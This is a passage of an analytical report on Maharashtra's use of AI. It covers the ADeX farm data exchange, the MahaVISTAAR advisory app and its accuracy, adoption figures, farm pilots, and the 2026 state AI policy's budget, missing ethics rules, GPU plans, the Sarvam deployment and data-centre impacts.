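The Agricultural Data Exchange (ADeX) is supposed to let developers find and use farm data without copying everything into one central store. It links existing databases, including AgriStack (the national register of farmers and their land), CropSAP (pest surveillance), Agmarknet (market prices) and Maha-DBT (state subsidy payments). Developers request data through the exchange, and if the records concern an individual farmer, the farmer must consent before the exchange passes them on.

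The system launched in February as MahaAgX, which appears to be ADeX under a new name. AI Spectrum India, a trade publication that covered the launch enthusiastically, reports that MahaAgX integrates more than 200 datasets and leaves farmers in control of their data. FinTech BizNews describes it as a platform for the "secure aggregation" of farm information, which sounds more like a central store. That would matter for security because a thief who breaks into a central store can take everything at once.

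Many useful services don't need personal data. A disease warning for a district can combine weather, crop type and season without identifying anyone. Consent matters more when a lender or insurer wants to know what a particular farmer grows and how the last harvest went. This information could help a farmer without formal accounts get a loan, but a lender could also use it to turn farmers down or charge them more.

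Whether consent protects farmers depends on what happens when they refuse. The state's World Bank-backed Project on Climate Resilient Agriculture (PoCRA) developed the exchange and worked on the advisory app. Its *Privacy Policy* tells people who disagree with its practices not to use its site and services. This rule is common for websites but would be a poor one for a system tied to subsidies, because few farmers could afford to stay out. India's data protection law offers little help yet, as its main duties begin only in May 2027. The state could fix much of this itself by guaranteeing that farmers who refuse to share data with companies will still get advice and subsidies.

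### How MahaVISTAAR answers a question

MahaVISTAAR, the state's advisory app, launched on 21 May 2025, according to Pawar (2026) in *AI Farmer*. The cabinet approved the policy almost four weeks later, so the app is better seen as a project the policy adopted than as one of its results. Elets eGov reported that the agriculture department built the app with the EkStep Foundation, an Indian non-profit, and other partners. MahaVISTAAR belongs to the national VISTAAR scheme, whose own service, Bharat-VISTAAR, began its first phase in February 2026, according to NITI Aayog's *How Bharat-VISTAAR Is Connecting 140M+ Farmers to Smarter Agriculture*.

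Farmers register with a phone number and choose their district and village. They can then type or speak a question in Marathi or another local language. According to the World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026), the software then translates the question if necessary, searches sources such as research institutes and the agriculture department, and returns a short answer that shows where the information came from.

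The app runs on OpenAgriNet, an open-source network that connects AI advisers to official data. According to a slide presentation by Jagadish Babu, EkStep's chief operating officer, the network uses a language model mainly to work out what the farmer needs and to phrase the reply, because the model's own knowledge dates from its training. The facts come from the institutions responsible for them, such as the meteorological department for weather and the Indian Council of Agricultural Research (ICAR) for crops (Babu, in *OpenAgriNet*).

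In Babu's example, a farmer asks whether their wheat is at risk of disease this week. The software finds that the district has had 82% humidity, temperatures of 18 to 24°C and four foggy days. Satellite monitoring shows the growth stage of the local wheat, and ICAR's database lists the conditions that favour yellow rust, a fungal disease. The software combines this information, warns of a high risk, and recommends inspecting the crop in two or three days and applying fungicide only if there are lesions.

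This is sensible advice, and the inspection protects the farmer if the forecast is wrong. But the weather and crop data in the example cover a whole district. The average district in Maharashtra is about 8,500 square kilometres, and rain can vary a great deal across an area that size. News On AIR reported on the day the cabinet approved the policy that the state plans to install automatic weather stations at village-council level. These could improve the advice more than a better language model would.

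The state does not appear to have said which language model the app uses or how often its answers are wrong. The nearest evidence is from 2024, when Namita Singh presented tests of an early VISTAAR bot at the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology. The developers had a language model re-rank the passages the bot retrieved so it would answer from the most relevant ones. The share of answers containing invented information fell from 23% to zero, and the share containing irrelevant information from 37% to 3%, but each answer cost six times as much. These results show the design can work, but they come from a prototype and an older model.

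Official sources don't prevent every mistake. If the software misrecognises a pest's name spoken in a rural dialect, it may give accurate advice about the wrong insect. Showing the source won't help a farmer who can't read it. Similarly, if the photo tool gives a wrong diagnosis, the recommended treatment may be correct for a different disease. The farmer then pays for a useless spray and loses time while the real problem spreads.

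*Leveraging Synthetic Data for Question Answering with Multilingual LLMs* (2025), a paper on farm advice in English, Hindi and Punjabi, described multilingual farm chatbots as promising but noted that nobody had evaluated them quantitatively. There still seems to be no such evaluation of MahaVISTAAR. Agronomists could run a basic test cheaply by grading a few thousand real questions and answers, and the state could publish the error rate for each crop and language.

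### How many farmers use it?

Fadnavis said in February 2026 that the app had reached 30 lakh (3 million) farmers. By June the agriculture minister, Dattatray Bharane, put the figure at 40 lakh, according to the news agency IANS in *Maharashtra's Rs 36,585 Cr Loan Waiver & New Farm Tech* (2026). That would be about one farmer for every four holdings. The same month, Pawar reported that the app had just passed 10 lakh downloads.

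The official figures are more believable. Pawar's own article lists about 475,000 registrations in just six of the state's 36 districts. The other number may be lower because Google's app store shows downloads in broad bands, so an app with 3 or 4 million downloads would appear as "1M+".

Downloads don't show whether farmers keep using the app, though. AppGoblin, a site that tracks mobile apps, estimated in March 2026 that the app had 2.8 million installs but only about 220,000 monthly active users, or 8%. The estimate of active users looks unreliable, because AppGoblin also counted 537,000 new installs in four weeks, and anyone who opened the app after installing it should count as active. Either the estimate is too low or many people never opened the app after installing it. March is also a quiet month compared with the sowing season in June and July. The state must have the actual number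 of active users, which would be more informative than the download count.

Some farmers like the app. Manoj Mahajan, who farms near Nagpur and is a director of a farmers' company, told Pawar that even people with little education could use it by voice. He wanted a WhatsApp version that could also read soil test reports.

Fadnavis acknowledged at the conference that not every farmer has a smartphone, uses apps or wants information in Marathi. The central government's Press Information Bureau (PIB) also describes uneven access to smartphones, internet connections and digital skills nationwide. The telephone service is a good response because it works on any phone and requires no reading. The Bhili model addresses the language problem for one group, but the state has published no figures on how many people use either service.

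### Tools from Mumbai and Baramati

Wadhwani AI, one of the innovation centre's supporters, had worked on farm tools for years before the policy. The brothers Romesh and Sunil Wadhwani founded it in Mumbai in 2018. It also develops health tools, including some for tuberculosis. Its best-known farm tool targets bollworms, caterpillars that eat cotton from inside the boll, where sprays hardly reach them.

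Farmers hang traps that attract adult moths with a synthetic scent, then photograph the catch. The software counts the moths of each pest species, compares the count with the level at which spraying becomes worthwhile, and advises the farmer to spray or wait. The farmer can lose part of the crop if the software counts too few moths, or waste money on pesticide if it counts too many. Counting moths is a much narrower task than answering any question about farming, so the tool is easier to test. Farmers can also check the count by looking in the trap.

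The 10,000-farmer pilot comes from the Agricultural Development Trust in Baramati, a town in Pune district. It combines data from satellites, drones, soil sensors and weather records into a "digital twin", a computer model of a field that changes as new data arrives. The pilot uses this model to advise each farmer on water, pests and inputs. At a meeting about the pilot, the trust's chief executive, Nilesh Nalawade, called the trust's earlier AI project on sugarcane a success, according to Hindustan Times' *State to launch AI-based farming pilot project with 10,000 participants* (2026). As with the Nagpur police pilot, this assessment comes from the organisation that ran the trial.

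Even if the sugarcane results are real, they may not carry over to other crops. Farmers in Maharashtra irrigate their sugarcane, so a sensor that shows when the soil is wet enough can save a lot of water. The new pilot also covers cotton, soybean and pigeon pea, which farmers mostly grow on rain alone. On rain-fed fields, a sensor may show that the soil is dry, but the farmer has no water to add. The pilot could show whether the advice helps with these crops if the state also followed similar farmers who don't get it, and had someone other than the trust measure yields and costs.

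### Debt, prices and water

There is some evidence that farmers act on AI advice. In 2025 the central government sent AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival by text message to 38.8 million farmers in 13 states. Between 31% and 52% of those surveyed said they had changed their sowing or land preparation as a result, according to PIB. Good timing can save a farmer from buying seed twice when the first rains fail. But the figures are self-reported and don't show whether harvests or incomes improved. The use of plain text messages also suggests that a useful service doesn't always need a chatbot.

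The strongest doubt about the policy is that many farmers' worst problems have little to do with a lack of advice. In June 2026 Bharane announced a loan waiver of Rs 36,585 crore for 56.24 lakh farmers, or about Rs 65,000 each, which is 73 times the AI policy's three-year budget in total. An app can show a farmer onion prices in three nearby markets, but the farmer still loses money if all three are below the cost of growing the onions.

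Supporters can fairly answer that the policy was never meant to solve these problems alone. The state also gives 44 lakh farmers free electricity and has a Rs 5,000 crore scheme for farm investment. The second phase of PoCRA, at US$700 million, pays for water storage, irrigation and better soil in 21 districts. The AI budget is small by comparison, and it would probably pay for itself if the advice saved each holding one unnecessary spray.

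PoCRA will track household farm income and the number of people using digital services in its districts. These figures won't isolate the app's effect, because the same villages are also getting ponds and drip irrigation. The state could measure that effect by introducing new features, such as the telephone service, in some randomly chosen villages a season before the rest and comparing what farmers in each group spend and earn.

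## The state AI policy and the technology base in Mumbai and Pune

The police and farm programmes each belong to one department. The Maharashtra AI Policy 2026 is meant to cover the rest of the government and private business, with shared computing, subsidies, training and ethical rules. It is the broadest of the three and the least developed.

In 2023 Maharashtra adopted a new IT industry policy that treated AI as one of several emerging technologies. In February 2024 it signed an agreement with Google on AI projects in fields such as farming and health. In January 2025 Ashish Shelar, the state's IT minister, told officials to draft a separate AI policy in line with the IndiaAI Mission, the central government's programme for computing, models, data and training.

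In April 2025, while drafting its AI policy, the state agreed with Microsoft to set up three AI centres. The Mumbai centre was to analyse maps and satellite images, the Pune centre to work on forensics, and the Nagpur centre to support policing through MARVEL. Police in Nagpur district began using MahaCrimeOS AI the same month. Much less is known about what the Mumbai and Pune centres have done. On 4 December 2026, Prahaar's *महाराष्ट्रात AI क्रांतीला वेग!* (2026) reported Rs 24 crore for AI centres of excellence in Navi Mumbai, Pune and Nagpur. The cities are nearly the same, but it is unclear whether these are the Microsoft centres under a new budget or a separate set.

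The cabinet approved the AI policy on 29 April 2026. Some reports date it to 6 May, which is probably when the state issued it formally.

### The seven pillars

The fullest public account of the policy is the government's statement, which The Hitavada's *Mah announces AI policy, envisages Rs 10,000 cr investment* (2026) reported at length. The statement divides the policy into seven "pillars". The computing pillar is measured in graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train and run most AI models.

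| Pillar | What the state plans |
|---|---|
| Computing | At least 2,000 GPUs, offered to government departments as a shared service; AI cities in five "innovation" zones |
| Data | Datasets in Marathi, regional dialects and tribal languages; a State AI Data Exchange |
| Skills | A training centre run with industry and universities; AI training for 2 lakh people |
| Small firms | 20% of the cost of adopting AI for 5,000 firms; an online hub of AI tools |
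| Start-ups | 12 incubators; grants of up to Rs 1 crore, or Rs 1.25 crore for companies led by women; a Rs 500 crore venture fund |
| Centres of excellence | Six, for health, agriculture, education, urban development, Marathi language and culture, and finance and revenue |
| Ethics | A permanent framework for ethical AI; a yearly "AI readiness audit" in every department |

### What the state has promised to spend

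Headlines about the policy usually cite Rs 10,000 crore (about US$1.1 billion), which is the investment the state hopes to attract by 2031, not its own budget. The largest sum the state has promised is Rs 250 crore, half of the Rs 500 crore venture fund, and it expects industry to provide the other half. Hindusthan Samachar's *Maharashtra announces its AI policy* (2026) gives each share as Rs 2,500 crore, but that must be a misprint, because the same sentence puts the whole fund at Rs 500 crore.

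Most of the other incentives have a set rate but no stated total. The state will pay up to 20% of a company's fixed capital investment, waive stamp duty and take Rs 2 off each unit of electricity for ten years. If the whole Rs 10,000 crore went into buildings and equipment and earned the full subsidy, the state would owe Rs 2,000 crore, eight times its share of the venture fund. The actual cost would be lower, since companies also spend on salaries and software and some won't qualify, but the venture fund could still easily be one of the smaller items.

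The state also hopes for 1.5 lakh new jobs by 2031. Divided among those jobs, the investment comes to about Rs 6.7 lakh (US$7,300) each. That is plausible for software offices, where the main equipment is a laptop and a desk, but not for data centres, which cost a great deal and employ few people once they are running. The target counts only new jobs. Fadnavis expects AI to change about 70% of all jobs, and the state has given no estimate of how many will disappear.

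### The missing ethical framework

Fadnavis wants Maharashtra to be a "Reference State" for ethical AI, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Maharashtra Clears ₹10,000 Cr AI Policy*. Shelar said Maharashtra would be the first state with a separate framework for ethical AI. That is doubtful, because Tamil Nadu adopted a policy on safe and ethical AI in 2020. An ethical framework is also one of the main pillars of Rajasthan's policy, according to IMPRI's *Rajasthan AI/ML Policy 2026*.

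Having rules would matter more than being first, and Maharashtra does not appear to have published any under this policy. Its much smaller neighbour Goa released a full draft of its own policy, the Government of Goa's *Goa Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy 2026* (2026), at about the same time, so people there could read the policy they were asked to comment on.

The only concrete duty is the yearly audit, which the government's statement calls mandatory for every department. No public order appears to define the audit, name the auditors or require them to publish their findings. The word "readiness" suggests the auditors will check whether a department has the data, staff and equipment to use AI. A police force could pass such an audit even if its face-matching tool often picked out the wrong person.

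It is also uncertain whether the framework will reach the police. The Home Department is a government department, so the audit should apply to it, but MARVEL is a company and might fall outside. None of the six centres of excellence deals with policing. On 28 October 2026 the state set up three committees to run the policy, as Free Press Journal's *Maharashtra Sets Up 3 Panels To Monitor AI Projects* (2026) reported:

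- A steering committee under the chief secretary sets strategy and meets at least every six months. Its reported members come from seven fields, including finance, energy and revenue, but not from the Home Department.
- An executive committee under the IT secretary approves incentives and subsidies, and reviews progress every quarter.
- A technical committee checks whether proposals qualify and monitors the approved projects.

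None of the three has a reported duty to write or enforce ethical rules, though they could still take it on. For now, there is a committee for the subsidies but not for ethics.

Even a good framework would be a policy, not a law, so it wouldn't normally give people the right to sue if the software wrongly flagged them. National rules don't give them that right either. Global Voices' *India's race to adopt AI sparks a deeper question* (2026) describes the central government's November 2025 AI guidelines as non-binding. A bill that would require bias audits and restrict AI surveillance had not become law when that article appeared in April.

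Other parts of the state government have started to write their own rules. In June, the junior home minister promised the expert panel on operating procedures in response to an assembly debate about smart glasses that can secretly record people. Free Press Journal's *Maharashtra Govt To Set Up Expert Panel Within 30 Days* (2026) reports that members of the ruling parties used the debate to demand a framework for AI, though the cabinet had approved a policy two months earlier that promised one. In September the state appointed a ten-member committee to write ethical guidelines for higher education, according to Mhamunkar (2026), in *Maharashtra Forms AI Governance Committee To Transform Higher & Technical Education System*. Separate rules make some sense, since universities and police forces use AI differently, but somebody still has to settle the rules they share, such as how a person can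 challenge a machine's mistake.

### Are 2,000 GPUs a lot?

Maharashtra's planned GPU capacity is large for a state government, but not for India. The IndiaAI Mission signed up companies to supply 18,693 GPUs in its first round of bidding and is now adding another 10,000, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The central government counted more than 38,000 GPUs in the national pool by late 2025, so Maharashtra's plan would add about 5%.

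The Mission's prices also give an idea of what the plan might cost. After three rounds, the average of the lowest bids was about Rs 115 per GPU per hour. At that price, renting 2,000 GPUs around the clock would cost about Rs 200 crore a year. Buying them might be cheaper over several years, but the state would have to replace them as they aged.

Weak demand is the bigger problem. A senior central government official told Business Standard that "there is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now", and the government has agreed to let suppliers sell computing time to customers abroad. If the national pool has spare capacity, Maharashtra could probably help its start-ups sooner by paying their fees to use it. A state service would still be useful for sensitive records that departments don't want to put on a shared commercial cloud.

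At the end of May, Fadnavis said that the state was creating the service and that start-ups and researchers would also be able to use it, as News On AIR's *Maharashtra govt to create AI Innovation Regions across the state* (2026) reported. There is no public sign that it has opened. Neighbouring Gujarat was running a shared GPU service for departments, institutions and selected start-ups by September, according to IANS's *Gujarat rolls out state-wide GPU framework to support AI projects* (2026).

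### Computing in Navi Mumbai and Pune

The greater Mumbai area has about half of India's data-centre capacity. Undersea internet cables come ashore there, and the banks are nearby. Many of the newer data centres are in Navi Mumbai, the planned city across the harbour.

Yotta Data Services, which belongs to the Hiranandani property group, opened its first large data centre there in 2020 and offered about half of the GPUs in the IndiaAI Mission's first round. In August 2026 it was preparing to order 50,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs and 45,000 GB300s, according to Business Standard's *Yotta to order 50K Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs* (2026). The total is more than 47 times the number the state plans to provide. These GPUs were not yet running, however, and some may never come to Maharashtra because Yotta also has a large site near Delhi.

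The Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), a central government research body, runs a public AI supercomputer in Pune called AIRAWAT. In June 2023 it ranked 75th on the TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers, ahead of every other Indian machine, but newer computers have since pushed it well down the list. It has about 650 Nvidia A100 chips, a model from 2020, so even 2,000 GPUs of the next generation would be far more powerful. AIRAWAT can still train small models or adapt existing ones, and C-DAC offers time on it to universities, start-ups and public bodies. It is unclear how much of that time Maharashtra's departments use.

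### Models and companies

IIT Bombay leads BharatGen, a publicly funded project that builds text, speech and document models for Indian languages. The institute is also developing the state's disputed speech-screening tool. The central government's science department started BharatGen with Rs 235 crore, and the IndiaAI Mission awarded it a further Rs 988.6 crore in 2025, almost four times what Maharashtra is putting into its venture fund. In February 2026, BharatGen presented Param2, a model with 17 billion parameters that covers 22 Indian languages, including Marathi. Param2 is much smaller than the best American and Chinese models, but a department could run it on its own servers, which is an advantage for confidential files.

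Fractal Analytics, a Mumbai company founded in 2000, sells AI and data analysis mostly to large corporations. It listed on the stock market in February 2026, and the IndiaAI Mission has chosen it to build a reasoning model.

Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), also based in Mumbai, is India's largest IT company, with well over half a million employees. It shows why the state's job target is hard to interpret. In 2025 TCS announced it would cut about 12,000 jobs, or 2% of its staff, while moving further into AI. It has also started a data-centre business, with OpenAI as its first customer.

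Software companies based in Pune include Persistent Systems, Zensar and KPIT, which writes software for cars. Like TCS, they earn most of their money from clients abroad. They give the state plenty of engineers and people who could teach its AI courses, but they have had little reason so far to build stock-keeping tools for Marathi-speaking shopkeepers.

### What has started since April

The state has moved fastest on AI tools for its own officials, and it chose a company from another state to supply them. In June Fadnavis presented MahaAI, a platform for government departments, the Marathi newspaper Deshonnati reported. In August the state approved Rs 11.26 crore over two years for Indus, an assistant from Sarvam AI of Bengaluru, according to Outlook Business' *Maharashtra Clears ₹11.26 Cr Sarvam AI Deployment For Govt Departments* (2026). About 2,500 officials are to use it to draft notes,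 translate documents, research old policies and make scanned records searchable. On 28 October Fadnavis launched "MahaIndus", the Hindi news site Swarnim Pradesh reported. It appears to be the state's version of Indus.

The two-year budget may be too low because it is exactly double the first-year cost, and the state's discount lasts only 12 months. The state pays Rs 1,200 per user per month in the first year, compared with a standard rate of Rs 2,500. With set-up costs, maintenance and 18% tax, that year comes to Rs 5.63 crore. If the state then paid the standard rate for every user, the second year would cost about Rs 9.1 crore, and the total would be about Rs 3.5 crore over budget. The state could avoid this by negotiating a lower rate or dropping users who rarely open the program, so it should identify those users early.

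The terms on data are better. Sarvam says government data will stay in India and that the state will be able to inspect the company's systems, according to Open Magazine's *Maharashtra Puts AI to Work* (2026). The state has announced no equivalent right for MahaCrimeOS AI, which handles far more sensitive records.

The same approval includes a one-month trial of a Sarvam voice program that phones tuberculosis patients in local languages and costs Rs 3 a minute. If patients listen to the calls, the program would be cheap to expand.

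Research centres are harder to count because several schemes now fund them, and a single centre could count towards two or three official targets. In October the state launched CM-SRISTHI, a five-year programme that will create centres of excellence at major institutions and technology schools at public universities (Mhamunkar, 2026, *Maharashtra Launches ‘CM-SRISTHI’ Scheme*). The central government had approved 58 AI centres of excellence across India by July (*India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs*, 2026).

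There is no public sign yet that the venture fund has made an investment or that a small firm has received the 20% subsidy. This isn't surprising, since the committee that approves incentives has existed only since the end of October, so no one was in place to approve a payment for six of the policy's first seven months.

### Wider access or an investment scheme?

The strongest argument for the policy is that a small manufacturer in Nashik or a start-up in Nagpur often can't afford AI, while large companies already can. Shared computing makes AI products cheaper to build, and the subsidy makes them cheaper to buy. Public datasets in Marathi and tribal languages are perhaps the most valuable part, because a company has little reason to pay for data its competitors could also use.

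However, 5,000 subsidies would reach only about one in a thousand of Maharashtra's several million registered small businesses. A firm that spends Rs 10 lakh on AI would still pay Rs 8 lakh itself. The subsidy could persuade an owner who already has a use for AI in mind, but the training and the hub of ready-made tools would probably do more for one who doesn't know where to start.

The less generous reading is that the policy is an investment scheme with ethics added. The state set an exact electricity subsidy but left the ethical rules for later. Governments often work in this order, and it does little harm when the products don't exist yet. But some AI products already exist in Maharashtra, and the police have been using theirs since 2025.

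Data centres make the balance between public cost and private gain harder to judge. In June 2026 the state approved power lines for a data-centre park worth about Rs 13 lakh crore (US$140 billion), according to *Maharashtra Govt Approves Power Infra For Rs 13 Lakh Crore Data Centre* (Ghosh, 2026). That is 130 times the AI policy's investment target of Rs 10,000 crore and around a quarter of the state's yearly economic output, so it is best treated as an ambition. But if even 1% of it were built and counted towards the policy, the state could declare the target met even if no small firms had adopted AI.

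It is also unclear whether data centres can claim the policy's electricity subsidy. A data centre drawing 100 megawatts all year would use 876 million units, so a subsidy of Rs 2 a unit would total about Rs 175 crore. The policy's own 2,000 GPUs would need only about 3 megawatts, including cooling, so the worry about power applies to the private data centres.

The effect of data centres on Mumbai's air is already disputed. In 2025 The Guardian and SourceMaterial, a non-profit newsroom, linked their growth to the decision to keep a coal-fired power plant in eastern Mumbai running. The state has responded with a grid scheme that aims to raise the share of renewable energy from 17% to 50% by 2030, with 16,000 megawatt-hours of battery storage, according to CSIS's *States Weekly* (2026). Those batteries could supply a gigawatt of data centres for 16 hours, which is long enough to last through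 a night but too short for a cloudy week in the monsoon.

Water looks like a smaller problem for the city as a whole. A gigawatt of data centres would use about 43 million litres a day, or a little over 1% of Mumbai's supply, at a commonly used American average of 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour. Local effects could be much worse, especially if nearby data centres share one reservoir in the dry months before the monsoon.
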